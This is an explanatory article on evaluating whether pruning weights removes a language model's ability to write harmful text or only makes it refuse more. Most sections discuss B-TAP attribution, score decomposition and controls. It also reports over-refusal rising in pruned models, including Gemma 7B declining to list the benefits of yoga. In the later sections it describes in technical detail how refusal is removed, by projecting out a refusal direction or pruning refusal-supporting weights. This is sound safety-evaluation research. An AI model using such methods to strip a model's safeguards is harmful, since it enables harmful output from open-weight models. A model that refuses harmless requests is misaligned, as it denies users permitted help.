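# Refusal ablation with prefilling: testing whether a pruned language model has lost the ability to produce harmful text or only refuses more

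## What a lower harmfulness score can mean

Refusal ablation with prefilling is a method for evaluating a language model after researchers have deleted some of its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model writes. Several research groups have made such deletions and reported that the edited model produces less harmful text. This could be because the model has become worse at writing harmful text, or only because it refuses more often. To find out which, an evaluator edits the model again so that it largely stops refusing, supplies the first words of its answer, and scores what it writes from there.

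### Refusal, jailbreaks and pruning

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it to follow requests in a chat format, and usually to decline harmful ones, which produces an instruction-tuned model. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training favours the kind they rated highly. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, notes that such ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and that developers find it hard to specify good behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it in every setting. A refusal is any answer that declines the request, whatever reason it gives. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request.

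A model can refuse a question that it has the ability to answer, and jailbreaks exploit this. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak in the usual sense, as a prompt that wraps a harmful request in role play, a hypothetical scenario or an overriding instruction so that the model answers what it would decline if asked plainly. Some researchers also count edits to the model itself as jailbreaks. Such edits are a practical concern for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, modify them without the developer's oversight. Someone doing this could remove the model's refusals, but would have to restore any ability it lacked.

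Pruning means setting chosen weights of a trained model to zero. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes two choices that every pruning method involves: the unit to remove, which may be a single weight, a neuron or a whole layer, and the score that ranks the units for removal. For compression, the score should identify the units that matter least to the model's performance. The newer safety studies also prune, but they look for the weights that contribute most to harmful answers.

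To test whether the pruning worked, researchers give the model the same harmful requests before and after pruning and grade its answers. Each answer gets a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 for how specific and usable its help is, and the model's score is the average. StrongREJECT, a common grader introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024), gives zero both to refusals and to answers with no usable content.

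### Three explanations for a drop

Scoring both cases as zero makes sense for measuring how much help an attacker gets. But it makes a pruned model's low score hard to explain, because at least three different changes lower the average.

A lower harmfulness score may mean that the model refuses more. Pruning can raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on which weights are selected. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) pruned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, at a rate of 0.5%. When they selected weights to maintain safe behaviour, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When they selected weights to relax refusal, the rate fell to 55.4%. These changes are modest, but a study that reported only harmful answers could easily have presented the rise in refusals as a loss of harmful ability.

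A lower score can also mean that the model is too damaged to write coherent text, harmful or not. Xu and colleagues found this when they removed between 10% and 60% of the weights of several Llama-2 models and gave them prompts likely to draw out toxic text. With the simplest pruning method, which selects weights by size alone, the toxicity scores dropped close to zero, but the outputs were "not even language" and the automatic graders had marked gibberish as harmless. With the other pruning methods, however, bias stayed level or increased in tests where the model only had to choose between given answers.

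Broken text can also lower the harmfulness score on requests for harmful help. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) deleted growing numbers of units from a model, and a harmfulness classifier put the rate of harmful answers below 6% at every step. A second model checked whether the outputs were valid text. With 10% of the units deleted, it rejected all the outputs, so the low harmfulness rate at that point reflects broken text.

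A lower harmfulness score can mean selective loss, where the model has become bad at writing harmful answers but remains good at most other things. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters. Harmful answers fell sharply and most benign benchmarks changed little, although performance on instruction-following tasks dropped more than the rest. The pruned models also refused more often, even on some harmless questions, such as those about personal finance. But when Orgad and colleagues ablated refusal as well, harmful answers still fell sharply, often replaced by incoherent text. Increased refusal and selective loss can evidently occur together in one model, so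 an evaluator has to work out how much of the drop each accounts for.

### Splitting the score into its parts

Some simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose a model answers N harmful requests. Let r be the refusal rate. Among the answers that remain, let d be the share of degenerate output, meaning repetitive, incoherent or off-topic text that neither refuses nor helps. Let u be the mean score of the rest. That last group contains N(1 − r)(1 − d) answers, whose scores add up to N(1 − r)(1 − d)u, and all the other answers contribute nothing. Dividing by N gives the model's harmfulness score:

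H = (1 − r)(1 − d)u

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure both whether a model is willing to help and whether it is able to. It multiplies the two for each answer, and the formula extends this to a whole set of answers.

The equation is exact if every answer belongs to only one group and if refusals and degenerate answers score zero. But a model may decline in its first sentence and help in its second, and an automatic grader may give a few hundredths of a point to garbled text. If degenerate answers average g instead of zero, the score becomes (1 − r)[(1 − d)u + dg]. The correction is negligible for a model that rarely gives degenerate answers but can be large for one that usually does. For example, with d = 0.9 and u = 0.8, a g of 0.05 raises the term in square brackets from 0.08 to 0.125.

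Suppose a hypothetical unpruned model refuses a fifth of harmful requests and gives useful harmful answers to most of the rest. Pruned model A differs from it only in refusing far more often. Pruned model B refuses no more often than the unpruned model, but nine in ten of the answers it does give are degenerate.

| Model | r | d | u | Score H | H with r set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
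| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

On the ordinary score, A and B are almost the same, and both appear much less harmful than the unpruned model, which scores 0.61. With refusals removed, A rises to 0.76, the same as the unpruned model, while B stays at 0.08. When A does answer, its answers are therefore as harmful as they were before pruning.

These numbers don't show whether B's loss is selective, because they all come from harmful requests. A model that produces nonsense for nine in ten of those may do the same when someone asks for a recipe. Only a benign check can settle this. The evaluator gives B harmless requests that call for similar kinds of written answers and measures the share that come out degenerate. A share near 0.05 means the damage is selective, while one near 0.9 means the pruning has damaged the model's writing in general. A model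 with a selective loss might also write fluent answers that lack all the useful detail, in which case u would fall while d stayed the same.

Setting r to zero in a real model requires an intervention, and d and u may not stay the same afterwards. The requests a model refuses probably differ from the ones it answers, so the u measured on Model A's few answers might not hold for the other 90%. The intervention can also make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues found that prompts that get around a model's safety training tend to make its answers less competent. The unpruned model therefore needs the same intervention, and the fair comparison for B is 0.08 against 0.76.

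### Mistral-7B: fewer unsafe answers and many more refusals

The explanations are hard to separate without that step, as *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates. The paper presents pruning as a way to make existing models safer with few resources. Si, Li and colleagues collected a model's own safe and unsafe answers and scored each weight by how much more it contributed to the unsafe answers than to the safe ones. They then zeroed high-scoring weights in rounds, carrying several candidate models forward each round, until about 3% of the parameters were gone. For comparison, they also removed 3% in a single uniform pass.

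Si and colleagues mainly tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They counted an answer as unsafe if a safety classifier flagged it and it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This yes-or-no measure is cruder than a harmfulness score. The list also includes single words such as "illegal", so a helpful answer with a legal warning would not count as unsafe. They measured over-refusal on harmless prompts that sound adversarial. To measure utility, they had a second language model rate answers to ordinary requests from 1 to 10.

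| Measure | Before pruning | After pruning in rounds | After one uniform pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 22.8% | 1.17% | 11.2% |
| Refusals on HarmBench | 55.7% | 93.2% | – |
| Over-refusal | 22.7% | 46.0% | 36.3% |
| Utility (1 to 10) | 8.07 | 7.13 | 2.70 |

The fall in unsafe answers is larger than sampling error would explain, with 95% confidence intervals of 18.0% to 27.8% before pruning and 0.33% to 2.33% after. General damage is unlikely to be the main cause, since the pruned model still works, with a utility of 7.13. The uniform pass did heavy damage, lowering utility to 2.70, and the rate of unsafe answers still halved.

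More refusals are a much more likely explanation, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop they could account for. Si and colleagues counted 137 unsafe answers before pruning and 7 after, which implies about 600 answers each time. If the refusal rates cover the same answers, the original model did not refuse about 266 of them, and just over half of those were unsafe. The pruned model did not refuse about 41. If only the refusal rate had changed, about 21 of those 41 would have been unsafe, or 3.5% of all answers. Refusals alone could therefore have lowered the share of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 3.5%, which is close to nine-tenths of the whole drop.

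The difference between the 21 unsafe answers expected and the 7 that occurred still needs explaining. The model may have become worse at writing unsafe answers, or the requests it still answered may have been milder ones, on which the original model would also have done little harm. All seven unsafe answers concerned misinformation, which hints at some selection of this kind, but 41 answers are too few to tell.

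Si and colleagues also attacked the pruned model with four kinds of jailbreak. Pruning lowered the success rate of all four by more than half. Under one of them, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, 21.8% of attempts still produced an unsafe answer, compared with 1.17% for plain requests. The weights were identical in both tests, so the pruned model had been declining many requests for which it could still write an answer that the classifier flagged as unsafe.

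They also compared the probability the model assigned to particular texts before and after pruning, and the results support both explanations. The opening words of unsafe answers became less probable and refusal phrases more probable, which is consistent with the model having learned to refuse. But some specific harmful details later in an answer also became less probable, as would be expected if the model had lost some of its ability to produce harmful text.

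The pattern also varies between models. In Gemma-7B, over-refusal rose from 42.5% to 65.0% as unsafe answers fell from 5.67% to 1.00%. In a variant of Llama-3 whose later fine-tuning had weakened its safety training, unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 3.67%, and over-refusal also fell, from 43.0% to 24.3%. The Llama result is the paper's best evidence that increased refusal doesn't fully explain the drop in unsafe answers. It is not decisive, because over-refusal is measured on harmless prompts, and Si and colleagues don't report how often that model refused harmful ones. That rate could have risen even as over-refusal fell.

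None of their experiments removed refusal from a pruned model. They show that the formula's r rose a great deal on Mistral-7B, but they barely measure d and u. Testing whether the pruned model lost the ability to produce harmful text would require running the combined attack, refusal ablation followed by prefilling, on both the original and the pruned model.

### When pruning weakens refusal

Pruning can also lower refusal, so an evaluator can't assume a rise and correct for it. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) studied depth pruning, which removes whole blocks from the stack of layers that make up a language model. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of each model's blocks in four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the blocks that changed their input least, without regard to harmful content. The four models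 refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

The published figures don't show whether the models became more harmful, because Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and at most 51% after, so 1 − r rose from 0.03 to at least 0.49, about a sixteenfold increase. Its harmfulness score would also have risen unless (1 − d)u shrank by an even larger factor. That would be implausible in most models, but it is possible in this one because pruning had reduced its scores to zero in mathematics and function calling (producing a correctly formed instruction to another program).

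A response counted as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. This method agreed with a human reader on 92% of a sample of 240 responses. But garbled text seldom contains a refusal phrase, so it would usually count as a failure to refuse. Some of the apparent loss of refusal may therefore be garbled output, and an evaluator who wants to measure r and d separately has to sort the responses into more than two groups.

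A multiple-choice test of general knowledge would have badly underestimated the damage to the same four models if it had been the only benign check. The test only compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, and the four models kept between 57% and 87% of their original scores on it. None kept more than 7% of its original score in mathematics or more than 5% in function calling.

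## Choosing the weights to prune, and showing that the choice matters

Dhoka and colleagues chose which blocks to remove without looking at harmful content, so any effect on harmful answers was incidental. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the ability to write harmful answers and keep everything else. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), searches for harmful-generation weights, whose removal makes harmful answers less likely while mostly preserving performance on benign tasks. It scores every weight once on harmful answers and once on benign ones, then zeroes those that matter a lot for harmful answers but not for benign ones.

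How researchers choose the weights affects what they can conclude from the combined attack. If a pruned model scores low under the attack, but a model with the same number of weights removed at random scores just as low, the result is no evidence that the method found anything specific to harm.

### Scoring weights on harmful answers

The method needs examples of the behaviour to be removed. Orgad and colleagues took requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used 412 to score weights and 100 for validation. To get harmful answers, they ablated refusal in a copy of each model and had that copy respond to the requests.

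For each request and answer they computed a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer:

L = −log p(answer | request)

A model that is likely to write the answer has a low loss on it. The gradient, ∂L/∂W, is the rate at which the loss changes as a single weight W increases. B-TAP multiplies the gradient by the weight's value to get a score:

I = W · ∂L/∂W

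Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss should change by about −W · ∂L/∂W, which is −I. A weight with a negative score supports the harmful answer, because removing it should raise the loss and make the answer less likely, while a weight with a positive score works against the answer. One forward and backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights, so researchers don't have to test billions of weights by deleting them one at a time. They average the scores over all the harmful answers, so a weight that supports some answers and works against others ends up with a score near zero.

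Orgad and colleagues computed the scores on plain text, without the chat-format markers around each turn, because this worked much better. They suspect that with the markers present, the scores pick out weights that process the format instead of those that produce harmful content.

### Why the sign matters

B-TAP adapts an older pruning criterion called SNIP, which takes the absolute value of the same product. That makes sense for compression, where engineers want to keep any weight with a large effect and don't care about its direction. For removing harmful answers the direction is essential. Three invented weights illustrate this:

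| Weight | W | Gradient on harmful answers | Score I | Absolute score on benign answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Zeroed |
| Y | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.18 | 0.01 | Left alone |
| Z | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 0.60 | Spared |

Zeroing X raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.2, which multiplies the answer's probability by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. Zeroing Y would lower the loss by about 0.18 and make the harmful answer about 1.2 times as likely. If the weights were ranked by the absolute values of their scores, X and Y would rank almost equally, and a researcher might delete both, undoing most of the benefit of deleting X. Orgad and colleagues confirmed that pruning the weights with the most positive scores makes real models more harmful, and they used this as one way to weaken refusal.

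Of the three, Z has the strongest effect on the harmful answer, but benign answers depend on it even more, so B-TAP does not prune it.

The scores are estimates that assume the loss changes linearly as a weight shrinks to zero and that each weight's effect is independent of the others. If the gradient changes as X shrinks, zeroing X might raise the loss by 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the joint effect of deleting thousands of weights can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), which applies B-TAP to a different behaviour, uses the estimates only to select weights and measures every effect after zeroing them. Its score has the opposite sign, −W · ∂L/∂W, so a high positive score marks a weight for removal.

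### Sparing the weights that benign tasks need

To find weights like Z, Orgad and colleagues scored all the weights again on 412 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. Earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety from the collection. A sample of 128 worked less well, and samples larger than 412 brought no meaningful improvement.

They used the absolute value of the score on this benign data because they wanted to preserve every weight that strongly influences benign answers, in either direction. They also considered the sign less reliable and harder to interpret for this data. Signed scores for pruning and absolute scores for preservation gave the best trade-off of the combinations they tried.

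The set of weights to delete is then

S(p, q) = S_harm(q) − S_benign(p)

where S_harm(q) contains the fraction q of all weights that most support harmful answers, S_benign(p) contains the fraction p with the largest benign scores, and the minus sign means removing from one list everything that also appears on the other. Raising q deletes more weights, and raising p protects more. The rule doesn't weigh harm against benefit for each weight. A weight that narrowly misses the protected list is deleted if it is high enough on the harmful one, however close the two scores are. Orgad and colleagues therefore had to choose p and q with some care.

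They used the validation requests to choose the pruning setting. Among the settings that brought the StrongREJECT harmfulness score below 0.1, they took the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If no setting got below 0.1, they took the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that kept at least 95% of the original trivia accuracy. They ran the final tests on HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, so the reported drop is not just a result of tuning on the test questions.

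The selection rule limits comparisons between models. The search for lower harmfulness ends once a setting is under the threshold, and Orgad and colleagues note that better settings may exist. They warn that a larger drop in harmfulness in one model does not necessarily mean that harmful generation is easier to separate in that model. Comparing models on this would require testing a range of settings for each and measuring the reduction in harmfulness at the same loss of utility.

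The chosen settings delete no more than about 0.001% of a model's weights. Si and colleagues removed about 3% of Mistral-7B, a share at least 3,000 times as large. Removing so few weights makes general damage a less likely explanation for a drop in harmfulness, but does not rule it out. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work that found individual "super weights" whose removal can cripple a whole model.

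### Would other weights have done the same?

Their random control tests whether deleting this many weights anywhere would have lowered the harmfulness score. For each module, such as a single weight matrix, they sorted the targeted weights into 20 bands by absolute size, then randomly drew the same number of other weights from each band. This gave the random set nearly the same distribution of sizes as the targeted set. Matching by size matters because the score I is proportional to W, so B-TAP tends to select large weights, and deleting large weights could do more damage whatever their function.

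Over three random draws, harmfulness stayed at the unpruned model's level under every attack tested, and utility didn't change. The number, sizes and rough location of the deleted weights therefore can't explain the drop in harmfulness from pruning the chosen weights.

Comparing the targeted weights with random ones is a fairly weak test. Most individual weights in a model of this size make almost no difference, so nearly any set selected for a strong effect on something would do more than a random set. Orgad and colleagues deliberately didn't match the random weights by neuron, since concentration in particular neurons could be part of why the targeted set is effective. As a result, the control can't show whether the exact weights matter or only the neurons they belong to.

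In a stricter comparison, Orgad and colleagues kept the same scoring method but left the top-scoring weights in place and pruned the next group of the same size. If B-TAP's ranking only separated influential weights from unimportant ones, pruning either group should have worked about equally well.

Deleting the next-ranked weights also reduced harmfulness, but consistently less than deleting the top group. The difference was small under prefilling alone. Under the combined attack, the model without the next-ranked weights kept substantially more of its harmful ability than the model without the top group. One likely reason is that deleting the next-ranked weights works partly by making the model refuse more, and the combined attack removes refusal. An evaluator who used only prefilling could have concluded that the two groups were nearly interchangeable.

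The gap between pruning the top-ranked weights and the next-ranked ones was large in Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, though pruning the next-ranked weights also reduced utility less there. The gap was modest in Llama-3.1-8B, where the main difference was that pruning the next-ranked weights damaged instruction following more. Pruning the top-ranked weights worked best in all three models, but no sharp boundary separates the weights involved in harmful generation from the rest.

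### Can the method remove anything?

Neither of these controls tests whether B-TAP can remove almost any ability without affecting the others. If it can, a clean removal of harmful generation would reveal more about the method than about how the model organises harmful generation. Orgad and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to factual knowledge. They had each model answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, scored the weights on those answers, and pruned at a range of values for p and q. At each setting they measured trivia accuracy and, under prefilling, harmfulness.

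When pruning targeted factual knowledge, trivia accuracy and harmful ability fell together roughly linearly in all three models. When it targeted harmful generation instead, harmfulness fell steeply before trivia accuracy dropped much. The paper calls how far harmful generation can be reduced before utility falls with it "separability". Of the two targets, only harmful generation is separable by this measure, so the method doesn't automatically produce separability.

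The comparison is somewhat lopsided, though, because a usable harmful answer needs facts, while a trivia answer doesn't need the ability to write harmful instructions. Pruning factual knowledge would therefore be expected to damage harmful answers, even if pruning the harmful ability left trivia answers intact. The benign examples that decide which weights to spare may also protect weights that hold facts, which would make factual knowledge harder to prune without damaging other abilities. A benign ability that depends less on general knowledge, such as writing in a particular genre, would be a useful further control.

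Orgad and colleagues also couldn't isolate Llama-3.1-8B's ability to detect whether a request is harmful. When they tried to prune it, the model's trivia accuracy and the coherence of its text declined at the same time. In Qwen2.5-14B, they could prune detection and leave most other abilities intact. Whether an ability can be pruned separately therefore depends on the model as well as the ability.

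Researchers can also target behaviours other than harmful generation in this way. Shapira and colleagues used B-TAP against factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one. They scored weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 512 examples per model in which that model had given way to the user, protected weights important for neutral questions and general instructions, and zeroed just 1,000 weights. Sycophancy fell on new questions, on a dataset not used to select the weights, and under kinds of pressure that the examples hadn't included. Performance on reading, factual recall and coding stayed close to the original. As in the harmfulness study, pruning random weights of similar size from the same matrices left general performance largely unchanged. Orgad is an author of both papers, so this work extends the method but doesn't independently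 replicate it.

### What pruning costs on benign tasks

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on 17 benign benchmarks or so, covering trivia, general and scientific knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. Most results changed little. They give exact figures for some of the measures in two models:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
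|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia accuracy | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Average of reasoning and comprehension tests | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of trivia answers (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

These losses are small but not negligible. The reasoning and comprehension average comes from six multiple-choice tests, three with two options per question and three that mostly have four, so random guessing would score about 0.375. Llama's margin above chance fell from about 0.255 to 0.205, a loss of a fifth, and Qwen's fell by about a seventh. Trivia accuracy is weaker evidence of preserved utility than it appears, because Orgad and colleagues used it to choose p and q. The coherence figures suggest that pruning doesn't generally break the models' text, but trivia answers are short. A model could score well on them and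 still become incoherent over a page of instructions, which is closer to what a harmful request usually calls for.

The largest drop was in instruction following. One of the two tests uses prompts from Alpaca, which was also used to choose which weights to spare, so if anything it should have favoured the pruned models. Orgad and colleagues concluded from the rise in refusals of harmless requests that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal.

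That probably explains part of the drop. But the weights were selected for supporting answers that comply with a request, so some of them may help the model comply with any request, harmful or not. An evaluator could separate these two explanations by repeating the instruction-following tests on both the original and the pruned model after refusal ablation. If the gap between the models closed, refusal would account for it, but if it remained, the pruning would have removed something broader than harmful generation.

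The loss of utility from pruning also depends on the size of the model. Orgad and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models under prefilling. They could not separate harmful generation from utility in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They could in the 7-billion model, but with a significant loss of utility, and the 14- and 32-billion models gave the best results. Failure to reproduce the effect in a small model would therefore be only weak evidence against it.

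### Damage that standard benchmarks miss

A pruned model can do well on many benchmarks and still have lost an ability that none of them tests. In the sycophancy study, Shapira and colleagues found that their pruned models performed almost as before on standard tasks and were just as good at learning the meaning of arbitrary labels from a few examples in the prompt. But the models accepted corrections from experts, reference works and tools less often, even when their own first answer was wrong.

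Shapira and colleagues found the problem because they looked for the useful behaviour most similar to the one they had removed. For harmful generation, the equivalent would be to test benign requests on closely related topics, such as explaining how a common scam works so that people can avoid it.

Perplexity is a particularly poor substitute for such tests because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, averaged over all the words, so damage to a single skill may barely affect it. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) studied this in GPT-2, a small older model in which other researchers had already traced how one skill works. The skill is completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For this, the model mainly uses a circuit of 26 attention heads, which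 are components that carry information between words.

| GPT-2 version | Perplexity | Correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% of neurons removed, chosen by weight size | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 30% of attention heads removed at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |

The model that lost neurons had lower perplexity than the other pruned version but did far worse on names. It scored 17.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so it was not just guessing. All 26 heads remained, but several now favoured the wrong name. Neither measuring perplexity nor checking that the relevant components had survived would have revealed the problem.

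Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed a far larger share of the model than B-TAP does, and perplexity rose more than sixfold, a clear sign of serious damage. Their result still means that the small rises in perplexity in the models Orgad and colleagues pruned, from 6.8 to 7.1 and from 5.2 to 5.6, are weak evidence that every benign skill survived. It doesn't suggest that those models have similar faults.

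### Transfer between harm types

The requests used for scoring cover many kinds of harm, so B-TAP might be selecting separate groups of weights for malware, hate speech and so on. Orgad and colleagues tested this by selecting weights using requests about one kind of harm and measuring the effect of pruning them on another. Some requests belong to more than one category. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data is also a privacy violation. To prevent overlap, they had a language model label every AdvBench request with all the categories that applied. When testing transfer from malware to privacy violation, they scored weights using only malware requests with no privacy label, which they checked by hand, and removed any malware requests from the privacy test set. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 requests remained for scoring, because pruning based on smaller samples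 often damaged the model's utility.

Pruning weights selected from one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the other for almost all pairs of categories. Pruning for malware, for example, also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The measurements used the combined attack, so a rise in refusal can't easily account for the reductions.

The sets of weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlap. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of weights that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In all three models, the index was higher between two kinds of harm than between a kind of harm and trivia. In Qwen2.5-14B, the index between harm and trivia was close to zero.

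The overlap between the weights selected for two behaviours is easier to judge when compared with the overlap from selecting weights twice for the same behaviour. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection for sycophancy with fresh examples, 70% to 85% of the 1,000 weights were the same, a Jaccard index of about 0.54 to 0.74. When they instead selected weights for updating on reliable sources, about a third were the same as for sycophancy, an index of about 0.2. Even repeated runs on a single behaviour don't select identical sets, so two kinds of harm could share a mechanism and still have an index well below 1.

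Trivia is an imperfect comparison for the overlap. The harmful answers are mostly long and comply with a request for help, while trivia answers are a few words, so some of the weights shared between kinds of harm could support long, compliant answers of any sort. B-TAP's benign list should exclude many such weights, but the drop in instruction following suggests it misses some. A stricter test would compare the harmful sets with weights selected using long, harmless how-to answers.

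The transfer results explain a change in the paper's title. The earlier title, still listed by the ICML 2026 conference, was *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The current title replaces "unified" with "shared across harm types", which fits the evidence better. Transfer shows that different kinds of harmful answer rely on some of the same weights, but each kind may also depend on weights of its own. Orgad and colleagues state that the selected weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since a model that keeps only those weights stops working.

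In the earlier abstract, Orgad and colleagues also used the compact set of harmful-generation weights to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In the current version, they test that link directly by pruning harmful-generation weights before training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than pruning weights selected for emergent misalignment itself. They now treat harmful generation and emergent misalignment as distinct problems, so a low harmfulness score under the combined attack does not show that a model is protected against emergent misalignment.

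## Removing refusal, and checking that it is gone

The difference between deleting the top-ranked and the next-ranked weights became clear only after Orgad and colleagues also removed refusal. The combined attack therefore depends on refusal ablation working, and a failure is easy to miss. A pruned model that still refuses gets a low harmfulness score, as it did before ablation, but the evaluator now believes that refusal can't be the reason.

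### Two ways to remove refusal

Researchers ablate refusal by changing the model's activations or by pruning its weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, whereas weights stay the same from one text to the next. The activations at each word and layer form a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a pattern across that list.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations of chat models on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction r̂. They removed the part of every activation x that lies along it:

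x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The product r̂ᵀx measures how far x points along r̂. Subtracting that much of r̂ from x leaves the rest of x unchanged. For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of thousands, with r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the result would be (0, 4). An equivalent edit to the weights makes the change permanent by preventing the model from writing anything along r̂.

Arditi's team tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on 100 harmful instructions. Before ablation, the models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. Adding the direction increased refusal, and Gemma 7B even declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal and doesn't merely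 accompany it.

The pruning approach comes from 2024 work by Boyi Wei and colleagues. In Orgad and colleagues' version, the evaluator scores weights on the model's own refusals instead of on harmful answers and zeroes those that support refusing. They also tried this with B-TAP, which deletes far fewer weights, but it didn't properly remove refusal. Their sparser variant instead deletes weights that work against harmful answers, like weight Y in the earlier example.

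The denser, Wei-type pruning deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as the sparser variant. If the sparser variant deletes about as many weights as the main experiments did, the denser pruning removes very roughly 1% to 3% of the model. The combined attack uses the denser pruning, so the edit that removes refusal is much larger than the edit being tested.

Orgad and colleagues describe the overlap between the two sets of refusal weights as near zero (0.02% in Llama-3.1-8B), which would suggest that a model has several separate sets of weights whose removal stops it refusing. They don't state how they measured this overlap. If they used the Jaccard index, as they do elsewhere, the sets differ so much in size that the index could not exceed about 0.04%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. An index of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside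 the larger one.

### What to measure after refusal ablation

An evaluator needs to know how often the model still refuses, how harmful the unpruned model's answers have become, and how well it still handles benign tasks. Orgad and colleagues report all of these for two models with only their refusal weights pruned:

| Model | Refusal rate | Harmfulness score | Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | Trivia accuracy | Perplexity |
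|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 0.85 | 0.55 (prefilled) | 4.6 (prefilled) | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, denser pruning | 0.11 | 0.78 | 3.8 | 0.63 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparser pruning | 0.06 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unedited | 1.00 | 0.17 (prefilled) | 5.0 (prefilled) | 0.69 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, denser pruning | 0.19 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 0.64 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sparser pruning | 0.04 | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.69 | 5.3 |

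Both kinds of pruning removed most, but not all, refusals. The refusal rates come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot", and the error in such counts can be as large as the rates that remain. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared keyword counts with an automatic judge's verdicts and found that they differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model. The keyword counts were sometimes too low and sometimes too high, so adding a constant can't correct them.

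Leftover refusal also depends on the text around the request. Arditi and colleagues tested their ablated models with and without the default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. An evaluator should therefore measure leftover refusal with the system prompt and kind of requests that the final test will use.

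The check for remaining refusals has to cover both the original model and the pruned one. Pruning harmful-generation weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.99, so ablation has more refusal to remove in the pruned model. A low refusal rate after ablation in the original therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in the pruned model.

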